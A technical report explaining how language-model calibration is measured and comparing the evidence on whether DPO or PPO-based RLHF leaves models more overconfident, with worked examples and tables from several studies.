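# Calibration after direct preference optimization compared with PPO-based RLHF

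## What is being compared, and how is a model's confidence measured?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. When the text answers a question, these probabilities measure the model's confidence. For example, a model that gives option B a probability of 0.9 is confident in B. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with a confidence of 0.9, about 90% of them are correct. If only 70% are correct, the model is overconfident.

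Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text (pretraining) and later train it on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. This preference training makes the model more useful as an assistant but often makes it overconfident. The two main methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). In its classic form, RLHF trains a second model to score answers, then uses proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO trains the language model directly on the judgements, without a scoring model.

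*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) traces the calibration problem to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which showed that the model's calibration worsened after PPO training. DPO appeared the same year and became common in openly released models, but it was unclear whether it harmed calibration more or less than PPO.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a 2025 paper, compares three versions of the open model Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, one trained to imitate example answers, and one trained the same way and then with DPO. Only the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. The comparison includes no PPO version, so it shows that DPO can harm calibration but not whether it does more harm than PPO.

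### Two routes from the same preference pairs

Both methods normally begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the pretrained model to imitate example answers by raising the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) notes that this loss is lowest on average when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies, which is why it matters for calibration. If 70% of the examples of some kind end in "yes", the model minimizes the loss by giving "yes" a probability of 0.7.

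The next step is to collect preference pairs. The SFT model generates two responses to a prompt $x$, and a person marks the better one. The preferred response is called the chosen response, $y_w$ (w for "winner"), and the other is the rejected response, $y_l$. A dataset $\mathcal{D}$ contains many such triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$. Developers often reuse public datasets instead, with responses that came from some other model.

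To turn pairs into scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden quality score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the difference between two rewards sets the chance that a person prefers one response to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a reward one point higher gives 0.73.

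The PPO route fits a reward model to the pairs. Developers typically take a copy of the SFT model and put a layer on top that outputs a single number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. Training minimizes the average of $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$, so the score of the chosen response rises relative to the rejected one. Then the language model itself goes through reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal of this stage as

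$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$ given prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts from the dataset and responses sampled from the model being trained. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far that model has moved from the reference model. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the trained model's own responses, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

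In each training loop, the model writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty from each score. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that led to better results than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. It limits each update by setting a band around each token's previous probability (often 20% either way), beyond which moving further in the same direction doesn't improve the training objective. GRPO, a related method used in several of the comparisons, replaces PPO's learned estimate of the expected result with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

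The KL penalty bears directly on confidence. According to Rafailov and colleagues, it is there to keep the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and to prevent collapse onto single high-reward answers. A collapsed model gives its one answer a probability near 1 whether or not that answer is correct.

DPO uses the pairs without a reward model and without any sampling during training. In place of a learned score it uses the implicit reward of a response, which compares the model in training with the reference model:

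$$s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The implicit reward is positive if training has made the response more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less probable. The DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The average is over the pairs in the dataset, and the other symbols have the same meanings as above. The difference between the two implicit rewards is called the preference margin. The loss is therefore the same as for a two-way classifier that picks the chosen response, with the margin in place of the reward model's score difference.

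If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, the implicit rewards are about 0.07 and −0.07, and the margin is 0.14. The loss on this pair has fallen only from 0.69 to 0.63. To bring $\sigma$ up to 0.9, the ratio between the two probabilities has to grow by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so in a long response this change is spread over many tokens. With 200 tokens, the ratio needs to grow by only about 12% per token. When the response is a single answer letter, the whole change falls on the one token from which researchers read the model's confidence.

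*Foundations of Large Language Models*, a 2025 textbook, contrasts the two methods by how they use preference data. RLHF uses the data to train a reward model, which is then used to train the language model, while DPO trains the language model on the data directly. PPO-based RLHF is on-policy, since the model learns from responses it has just generated, whereas DPO is offline and uses a fixed set of responses, some of which the current model might never generate. Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from the same KL-regularized objective that RLHF uses. Under ideal conditions the two methods share an optimum, but a training run may stop far from it. DPO became popular mostly because it is convenient. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with much simpler implementation and more stable training. IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO are later offline methods that use different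 losses.

Neither formula contains a term for whether an answer is true or whether the model's probability matches its accuracy, so any change in calibration is a side effect of either method. Correctness affects training only to the extent that people prefer correct answers or, in some experiments, because researchers build the preference pairs or rewards from known answers.

### Three ways to read confidence

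"Confidence" can mean quite different quantities, and a training method may change one of them more than another.

Answer-token confidence comes from the probabilities that the model gives to its answer. It is easy to compute for multiple-choice questions. Xiao and colleagues tell the model to reply with a single letter, take the probabilities of A, B, C and D, and divide each by their sum. Suppose the model gives A 0.60, B 0.15, C 0.03 and D 0.02, and spreads the remaining 0.20 over other tokens, such as "The". Its confidence in A is then 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

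*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) computed confidence with and without the division for five open models. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the division raised Gemma-3-4B's AUROC (a score of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance) from 0.457 to 0.788. For GLM-4-9B, AUROC barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.826. An effect as large as the one on Gemma could easily hide a difference between DPO and PPO, so studies that compute confidence from token probabilities in different ways are hard to compare.

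Free-form answers are harder, since a model can word the same answer in many ways and the probability splits between them. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* deals with this by grouping answers that mean the same thing. Xie and colleagues instead use self-evaluation confidence. The model first answers, and then gets the question "Is this answer correct? Answer only Yes/No." The confidence is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No":

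$$\hat c=\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{Yes})}{\pi_\theta(\text{Yes})+\pi_\theta(\text{No})}$$

This takes only one extra token, and it turns a math problem or a trivia question into a two-way classification. It measures something different from answer-token confidence, because a model might produce an answer with high probability and still put most of its probability on "No" when asked whether that answer is correct.

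Verbalized confidence is a score that the model writes out. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) prompt the model to give a number from 0 to 10 along with its answer, then extract the number from the text. This method works even when a company does not give users access to token probabilities, and it measures the confidence that a chatbot user sees. But because the score is generated text, preference training can affect it like any other phrase. A model can learn to write "10" because people or reward models prefer assured answers, regardless of its token probabilities. The scale is also coarse. It has only eleven possible values, and most answers receive one of the top few, so many answers tie.

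### ECE, AUROC and the Brier score

Guo and colleagues call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every $p$ from 0 to 1, the share of correct predictions among those with confidence $p$ is $p$. If such a model makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, we expect 80 to be correct. Researchers can't check every value of $p$ with a finite number of predictions, so they sort answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, and a perfectly calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal.

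Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

$M$ is the number of bins, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in that bin, and $n$ is the total number of answers. $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of correct answers in a bin, and $\mathrm{conf}$ is the average confidence of all answers in that bin. A lower value means better calibration.

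Take ten answers. The model gives five of them a confidence of 0.9, and four of these are right. It gives the other five 0.6, and two of these are right. In the upper bin accuracy is 0.8, so the gap is 0.1. In the lower bin accuracy is 0.4 and the gap is 0.2. Each bin holds half of the answers, so

$$\mathrm{ECE}=0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.2=0.15$$

or 15 percentage points, as some papers would put it. Average confidence here is 0.75 and accuracy is 0.60, a difference that is also 0.15. This is no accident: whenever a model is overconfident in every bin, ECE is simply average confidence minus accuracy.

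Published ECE figures depend on how answers are binned and which answer options are counted. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Xie and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers. Xiao and colleagues report two versions of ECE. Confidence ECE uses only the option with the highest probability, as in the example. Classwise ECE uses all the options, so it also measures whether options that the model gives a 10% probability are right 10% of the time.

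A model can have a low ECE without its confidence being useful. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 25% probability to each option of every four-option question. It is right a quarter of the time and has an ECE of zero, but its confidence carries no information about which answers to trust.

AUROC measures that information as the probability that a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is chance. In the example, six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 12 of them and ties in 10, so AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so replacing every 0.9 with 0.8 and every 0.6 with 0.4 would leave it at 0.71, while ECE would fall to zero.

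The Brier score combines the two aspects. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome,

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-o_i)^2$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. The ten answers score 0.225, and the same answers with corrected confidences score 0.200. Correcting the confidences removes the part of the score that comes from miscalibration. What remains depends on how well confidence separates right from wrong, and on how often the model is right at all.

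### How a gain in accuracy lowers ECE

ECE can fall even when a model's confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 and gets 78% of them right, so its ECE is 0.17. If further training raises accuracy to 81% and the model still gives every answer 0.95, ECE falls to 0.14 while AUROC stays at 0.5. The Brier score has the same problem as ECE, since it falls from 0.20 to 0.17.

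This matters because preference training often changes accuracy along with confidence, and different methods change it by different amounts. Xie and colleagues ran into exactly this. They trained the model Qwen3-4B with GRPO and, separately, with DPO on data from the same tasks, and found that ECE went down under both. They attribute the fall to the gain in accuracy, which they say reduced the gap "mechanically" without touching the underlying problem. Their results on BoolQ show it well (the average confidences follow from their figures for the ten bins):

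| Qwen3-4B on BoolQ | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.844 | 0.994 | 0.149 | 0.817 |
| After GRPO | 0.877 | 0.997 | 0.120 | 0.819 |
| After DPO | 0.892 | 0.997 | 0.105 | 0.761 |

DPO improved calibration the most as measured by ECE. Average confidence was already near 1 and rose slightly, but accuracy rose by almost five points, which closed part of the gap between them. AUROC fell, so the DPO model's confidence had become less useful for telling its correct answers from its errors.

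The effect is strongest on easy tests. Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, asked OpenAI's reasoning models for their confidence on GSM8K, a set of simple math problems. The December 2024 version of o1 stated an average confidence of 100% and got 96.4% of the questions right, for a calibration error of 4 points. A model that always states 100% has a calibration error equal to its error rate, so its calibration error would be 90 points on a test where it got one question in ten right. Scale AI therefore treats high confidence on such a dataset as necessary but not sufficient for good calibration.

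AUROC also has weaknesses. It uses only the ranking of confidence scores, so it counts differences too small for a user to notice. In the Qwen3-4B model before further training, nine of the ten BoolQ bins had an average confidence of 1.000 to three decimals, yet accuracy across those nine bins ranged from 65% to nearly 100%, so the confidence differences that separated them were beyond the third decimal place.

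AUROC can also fall because a model has improved. In the ten-answer example, if training corrects two of the three wrong answers with 0.6 confidence and leaves every confidence unchanged, accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.8, but AUROC drops from 0.71 to 0.50 because the errors that were easiest to spot are gone. This could explain some of DPO's drop on BoolQ, but we can't tell how much from the summary scores. To find out, we would need to compare confidence on the same questions before and after training, or at least between models of about equal accuracy.

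## Which method leaves confidence worse when the starting model is the same?

On present evidence, neither method reliably leaves confidence worse. A fair test would start DPO and PPO from the same model, train both on the same preference pairs, and measure the same kind of confidence. A limited search found no study that does all of this. Three papers come close, but their results disagree. In one, DPO does better than a reinforcement learning method on ECE and worse on AUROC. In another, errors are larger after DPO than after PPO, and in the third there is almost no difference. Much of the disagreement disappears once we allow for accuracy, which also differs between the models.

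### Confidence from token probabilities

Xie and colleagues ran the most controlled of the three experiments, which also produced the BoolQ figures above. The experiment compared DPO with GRPO, not PPO. They drew 35,000 examples from the training sets of their benchmarks and trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,600 steps each. The SFT copy trained on correct answers. The GRPO copy generated eight responses to each prompt and received a reward of 1 for each correct response and 0 for each wrong one. The DPO copy trained on pairs in which the chosen response was the correct answer used for SFT and the rejected response was a random wrong label or, for math and trivia questions, an empty string.

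| Qwen3-4B, average of seven tasks | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.782 | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 0.820 | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 0.806 | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 0.813 | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT improved ECE and AUROC by far the most. DPO did better than GRPO on ECE but worse on AUROC. The table below shows which tasks account for these differences. The first four tasks use answer-token confidence, and the last three use self-evaluation confidence.

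| Task | Error rate, GRPO | Error rate, DPO | ECE, GRPO | ECE, DPO | AUROC, GRPO | AUROC, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.123 | 0.108 | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.819 | 0.761 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.198 | 0.182 | 0.189 | 0.172 | 0.786 | 0.803 |
| AG News (topic of an article) | 0.112 | 0.105 | 0.108 | 0.101 | 0.700 | 0.751 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 0.146 | 0.107 | 0.137 | 0.100 | 0.807 | 0.850 |
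| GSM8K | 0.058 | 0.062 | 0.052 | 0.047 | 0.799 | 0.629 |
| TriviaQA | 0.456 | 0.467 | 0.191 | 0.172 | 0.869 | 0.851 |
| TriviaQA with documents | 0.266 | 0.280 | 0.150 | 0.123 | 0.886 | 0.850 |

DPO has a lower ECE than GRPO on all seven tasks. On the first four, this is because DPO makes fewer errors at about the same confidence, the same effect seen on BoolQ. Both models have an average confidence of about 99.4% on these four tasks, and DPO's average ECE and error rate are both 1.9 points lower than GRPO's.

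DPO's deficit in AUROC depends on how confidence is measured. With answer-token confidence, DPO has the higher AUROC on three of four tasks. With self-evaluation, it has the lower AUROC on all three tasks. GSM8K accounts for DPO's lower average AUROC; without it, both methods average 0.811.

The GSM8K gap is probably too large to be explained by the choice of test questions. Of the 1,319 problems in the test set, the GRPO model got 77 wrong and the DPO model 82. Rechecking the least confident tenth of each model's answers would catch 35 of the GRPO model's errors but only 23 of the DPO model's. Above that tenth, the DPO model's confidence is little help in telling right answers from wrong ones, because it rounds to 1.000 in each of the nine remaining bins, while accuracy stays between 93% and 98% with hardly any trend.

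One possible cause is the use of empty strings in the preference pairs. Learning to prefer a correct solution to an empty string doesn't teach a model to tell good solutions from bad ones. But the TriviaQA pairs also used empty strings, and AUROC on TriviaQA is only slightly below GRPO's. The self-evaluation pairs, which paired a right verdict with a wrong one, should also have taught the model something about errors.

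Another possible cause is the way confidence was measured. For self-evaluation, Xie and colleagues retrieve only the 20 most probable tokens and treat the probability of any other token as zero. If training pushes "No" out of the top 20, the computed confidence is exactly 1, so all such answers tie. DPO could easily do this. Beta was 0.05 in this experiment, half the value in the earlier example, so the ratio between the probabilities of the two one-word verdicts would have to grow by a factor of $9^{20}$, or about $10^{19}$, to bring $\sigma$ up to 0.9. "No" could drop out of the top 20 long before the ratio grew that much. The published bins are consistent with many ties but can't confirm that they occurred.

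On every task, the DPO model makes more errors than the GRPO model among the tenth of answers with the highest confidence. On BoolQ, 4.9% of these answers are wrong after DPO and 0.6% after GRPO, and on TriviaQA, 11.5% and 3.7%. But the least confident tenth of BoolQ answers contains 39% of the DPO model's errors, against 33% of the GRPO model's, even though DPO has the lower AUROC. GRPO therefore seems better for picking out answers that need no checking, while DPO is at least as good on BoolQ for finding the answers that need checking most.

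On TriviaQA, both models are underconfident at the low end and overconfident at the high end. In the four lowest bins, they give a confidence of 0.000 to answers that are right between 14% and 30% of the time. In the top four, they give 1.000 to answers that are right between 79% and 96% of the time. Self-evaluation is therefore almost a yes-or-no verdict. This was already true before the extra training, but the model switched to near-certainty too early, in a bin where only 34% of answers were right. Both methods moved the switch to the point where about half of the answers are right, which lowered ECE without making the model's confidence any more finely graded.

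How much does this say about DPO and PPO-based RLHF? Less than the controlled design suggests, for a few reasons:

- The GRPO reward is correctness, checked by a program. No reward model takes part, so whatever errors a reward model learns from human preferences can't affect the result.
- Qwen3's developers had already used GRPO as the last step of the model's training. The starting model was close to the ceiling of confidence on most multiple-choice questions, so neither method could do much further harm there.
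- The training settings do not equalize how far each model moves from its starting point. DPO had half the learning rate of the other two methods. It also saw 16 pairs per step, or 25,600 in all, while SFT saw 51,200 examples.
- The tables give no spread across repeated training runs, so we can't tell how much the gaps would vary with another random seed.

The finding about GRPO has some outside support. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compares SFT and GRPO on tasks where a model must choose a label. SFT lowered ECE to about 7% on CommonsenseQA and about 4% on a content moderation dataset, while GRPO barely improved it and left the models extremely overconfident. GRPO was about 3% more accurate on average, the reverse of the order in the Qwen3-4B experiment. One likely reason is that the GRPO models reasoned before answering and the SFT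 models did not. The comparison does not include a DPO model.

### Confidence that the model states

Leng and colleagues used standard PPO with a learned reward model and measured verbalized confidence. Their paper is mainly about reward models' bias toward high stated confidence and how to correct it. They never compare PPO with DPO directly, but they report results for each in separate tables. For Mistral-7B, both methods start from the same SFT model, OpenHermes-2.5, and the SFT rows are identical, so we can compare the PPO and DPO rows.

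The two models learned from different preference data. Leng and colleagues trained a reward model on a public dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs and then ran PPO on 20,480 prompts. For DPO, they used a public checkpoint, Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO, which another developer had trained from OpenHermes-2.5 on the developer's own data. The results below are for direct answers, which the model gives without reasoning first.

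| Mistral-7B, direct answers | ECE, SFT | ECE, PPO | ECE, DPO | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, PPO | Accuracy, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.1634 | 0.1772 | 0.1770 | 0.774 | 0.775 | 0.768 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.0952 | 0.0973 | 0.0845 | 0.882 | 0.890 | 0.892 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.3307 | 0.3335 | 0.2912 | 0.570 | 0.583 | 0.618 |
| Professional Knowledge | 0.4134 | 0.4303 | 0.4321 | 0.503 | 0.499 | 0.491 |
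| Object Counting | 0.5083 | 0.5008 | 0.5149 | 0.491 | 0.499 | 0.485 |
| GSM8K | 0.8628 | 0.8675 | 0.8704 | 0.090 | 0.097 | 0.089 |

On CommonsenseQA, the two methods raised ECE by the same amount, to within 0.02 points. DPO has the lower ECE on three of the six datasets, and PPO on the other three. Most of these differences are too small to interpret. CommonsenseQA, for example, has 1,221 test questions, so the standard error of accuracy alone is about 1.2 points, and randomly sampling the model's answers adds more noise. The only large difference is on TruthfulQA, where DPO's ECE is 4.2 points lower. Nearly all of that difference comes from DPO's accuracy, which is 3.6 points higher.

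The PPO and DPO models also had nearly the same ECE when they reasoned step by step before answering. On CommonsenseQA, ECE was 0.187 for PPO and 0.185 for DPO. On GSM8K, where step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy to nearly 60%, it was 0.415 for PPO and 0.418 for DPO.

AUROC for direct answers is slightly higher after DPO than after PPO on all six datasets, by 0.001 to 0.031. This difference matters little because all these AUROC values lie between 0.48 and 0.60, so stated confidence was nearly useless for spotting errors under both methods, as it had been before preference training.

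The results for Llama3-8B, the study's other model, show why ECE is a poor guide here. After PPO, its ECE fell on four of the six datasets with direct answers and on five of six with step-by-step reasoning. Leng and colleagues nevertheless summarize their results by saying that PPO worsened calibration, with higher ECE and lower AUROC. On GSM8K with reasoning, Llama3-8B's ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257 while its accuracy rose from 55% to 74%.

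To remove the effect of accuracy, we can add it to ECE. The sum equals average confidence if the model is overconfident in every bin, and is an upper limit on average confidence if the model is underconfident in some bins. For Llama3-8B, the sum rose after PPO in all twelve cases, including the nine in which ECE fell. The summary is therefore right that PPO made the model state higher confidence.

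The same sum compares PPO and DPO better than ECE does. The table below shows how many percentage points each method added to the average confidence of its SFT starting model. It includes a DPO version of Llama3-8B, another public checkpoint that Leng and colleagues tested. That version started from a different and less accurate SFT model than the PPO version did, so only the two Mistral columns share a starting point.

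| Change in average confidence, direct answers | Mistral-7B, PPO | Mistral-7B, DPO | Llama3-8B, PPO | Llama3-8B, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | +1.5 | +0.8 | +1.1 | +4.4 |
| SciQ | +1.0 | −0.1 | +1.3 | +2.5 |
| TruthfulQA | +1.5 | +0.8 | +1.8 | +4.8 |
| Professional Knowledge | +1.3 | +0.7 | +0.2 | +4.8 |
| Object Counting | +0.1 | +0.1 | +1.1 | +0.8 |
| GSM8K | +1.2 | +0.6 | +1.1 | +3.2 |

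DPO raised stated confidence about half as much as PPO did on Mistral-7B, but often two to four times as much as PPO did on Llama3-8B. PPO's effect was similar on both models, usually between one and two points, while DPO's varied a great deal. One team did both PPO runs with the same set of prompts, whereas the two DPO checkpoints came from different developers who used different data. The variation therefore probably reflects those training recipes more than anything inherent in DPO. If so, choosing between two DPO recipes can matter more for stated confidence than choosing between DPO and PPO.

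### Confidence from a separate verifier

Judging by its reported design, *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) has the best-matched comparison of DPO with PPO. It proposes a variant of DPO that gives less weight to doubtful preference pairs, and uses ordinary DPO and PPO as baselines. All methods started from the same supervised models, which came from two open families and had 7 to 8 billion parameters. The training data were 614,000 preference pairs on math, reasoning, question answering, summarization and dialogue. PPO used a learned reward model, and each setting had three random seeds.

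The paper groups answers by confidence and gives the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, averaged across tasks:

| Confidence | Gap after DPO (points) | Gap after PPO (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.5–0.7 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 9.2 | 7.9 |

DPO leaves confidence worse calibrated than PPO in every group, most clearly where confidence is highest. This is the most direct published evidence that DPO harms calibration more than PPO does, but there are good reasons not to rely on it.

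The most serious problem is that the confidence comes from outside checkers rather than from the models being compared. A separate verifier splits each answer into statements and assigns each statement a probability of being correct, and an AI judge supplies further confidence scores where these are available. Abas and colleagues also adjust the verifier's probabilities on held-out data to make them better calibrated. The table therefore shows how well these checkers predict the correctness of each model's answers. DPO might produce errors that are harder for a verifier to detect, but that would not show whether the DPO model assigns too much probability to its own answers.

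Accuracy could also explain the gap. PPO was 0.4 to 2.8 points more accurate than DPO on all four tasks that Abas and colleagues score by correctness. The differences in the table range from 0.2 to 1.3 points. If the verifier were equally confident in both models' answers, an accuracy advantage of this size would be enough to produce those differences.

The calibration figures are also hard to reconcile. In a separate table, DPO has an overall ECE of 0.101, or 10.1 points, which is larger than its gap in any of the four confidence groups, even though an average of the groups can't exceed the largest of them. The paper computes overall ECE with ten bins, so errors in opposite directions may cancel inside the wider groups, or averaging across tasks may hide some of the error, but Abas and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. SFT has an overall ECE of 0.112 in the same table, so DPO appears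 to have improved calibration slightly. This improvement also came with a rise in accuracy, from 52.3% to 58.7% on GSM8K. The table does not include PPO, so its overall ECE can't be compared with DPO's.

Other numbers in the paper contradict each other. Abas and colleagues report 42 GPU-hours for their own method and 48 for DPO, then describe their method as having about 15% overhead relative to DPO. Their formula for carbon emissions reproduces the 8.7 kg reported for their own method, but gives about 10 kg for DPO and 14 kg for PPO, where the paper reports 20 and 28. These errors don't concern calibration, but they suggest that nobody checked the numbers very carefully, which matters because the calibration difference between DPO and PPO is only about one point.

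### Experiments with one piece missing

Several other studies measured calibration after only one of the two methods. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) measured ECE over three epochs (passes through the training data) of RLHF, starting from a model that had already gone through SFT on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers. Calibration had worsened mostly during SFT. ECE did not get significantly worse during RLHF, and further epochs made no difference.

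In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, the SFT version of Mistral-7B was fairly well calibrated and the DPO version was not. The contrast with the previous result is weak evidence that DPO harms calibration and RLHF does not, because the two experiments differ in the model, the training data and the way of measuring confidence. The quality of the SFT stage might explain the contrast just as well, since later training has less room to worsen calibration if SFT has already made the model overconfident.

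*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) came close to a direct test. The paper generalizes DPO to other penalties for distance from the reference model and uses PPO as a baseline for reward and answer quality, but its calibration experiment includes only the DPO variants. With Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, ECE rose during DPO training, and it rose less with a larger beta (tested at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9). The task was to predict which of two responses people had preferred, with confidence computed from the probabilities of the two responses. A model can be overconfident about human preferences without being overconfident about facts, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the other measurements here.

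The same paper offers a theoretical reason why the distance from the starting model should matter. It proves that the ECE of a trained model can exceed that of its starting model by at most

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[2\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}}\Big]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the divergence between the two models on prompt $x$. In an experiment on film reviews, DPO also reached a given reward with less divergence than PPO, which would favor DPO. However, the limit is very loose. ECE can never be more than 1, and the formula already gives 1 when the divergence is 0.125. Beyond that point it rules nothing out. It remains useful as a warning about experimental design: a comparison of DPO with PPO means little if one model has moved much further than the other.

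The best models for a proper test are already public. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained pairs of DPO and PPO models from TÜLU 2 13B, an open SFT model, on five preference datasets. Within each pair, the DPO model and PPO's reward model learned from the same preference data, and PPO's prompts came from the same dataset. Four of the datasets had 60,908 examples each and the fifth had 20,465.

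The DPO and PPO models were compared on 11 benchmarks, none of which measures calibration. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average, with its largest gains in coding and safety. A limited search found no later calibration measurements for these pairs of models.

Measuring calibration on these pairs would avoid the problem with the other comparisons. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, every model scored between 54.9% and 56.0%, and no DPO model differed from its PPO partner by more than 0.7 points, so a difference in ECE of several points could not come from accuracy. The test would require little more than reading the probabilities of A, B, C and D from ten existing models. Comparing stated confidence would need more care, because the PPO models were far more likely to reason step by step on math and reasoning problems, and a model may state a different confidence after reasoning.

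| Study | Confidence measure | Which method did worse | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, multiple choice | Answer-token | GRPO on ECE; DPO has higher AUROC on three of four tasks | DPO's higher accuracy explains its lower ECE; GRPO is not PPO-based RLHF |
| Xie and colleagues, math and trivia | Self-evaluation | GRPO on ECE, DPO on AUROC | Empty strings as rejected responses; possible ties at a confidence of 1 |
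| Leng and colleagues, Mistral-7B | Verbalized | Nearly equal; PPO raised confidence slightly more | DPO model is a public checkpoint trained on other data |
| Leng and colleagues, Llama3-8B | Verbalized | DPO raised confidence more | Different SFT starting models and training data |
| Abas and colleagues | Verifier and judge scores | DPO, by 0.2 to 1.3 points | Confidence comes from outside the model; PPO is more accurate |
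| Ivison and colleagues | None | Not measured | None in the training data, which is the same for both methods |

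## What do released models show before and after DPO or RLHF?

In the released models that researchers have measured, confidence in wrong answers rises during supervised fine-tuning, then during DPO, and also during the reinforcement learning that sometimes follows. None of these models went through PPO-based RLHF, so they can't show whether PPO would have harmed calibration more or less than DPO did.

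Some developers publish a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each stage of training. Comparing the SFT and DPO checkpoints shows the effect of preference training, because both share the same pretraining and SFT. But the result applies to one model and one recipe, and it depends on the developer's preference data, beta, learning rate and number of training steps as well as on DPO itself. Comparing DPO with PPO would also require a PPO version of the same SFT model, like those that Ivison and colleagues released.

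### A comparison without an RLHF model

Xiao and colleagues measured answer-token confidence in four open models. They label three of them DPO and one RLHF. One test mixed 2,000 questions from MMLU, medical entrance exams and elementary science. The other used ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions. The scores below were measured before the extra fine-tuning that the paper proposes as a fix.

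| Model | Label in the paper | ECE, mixed test | Accuracy, mixed test | ECE, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | DPO | 0.1953 | 0.623 | 0.1212 | 0.781 |
| OLMo 2-7B | DPO | 0.1555 | 0.621 | 0.1325 | 0.664 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 0.2010 | 0.633 | 0.1318 | 0.757 |
| Vicuna-7B | RLHF | 0.1422 | 0.434 | 0.0852 | 0.523 |

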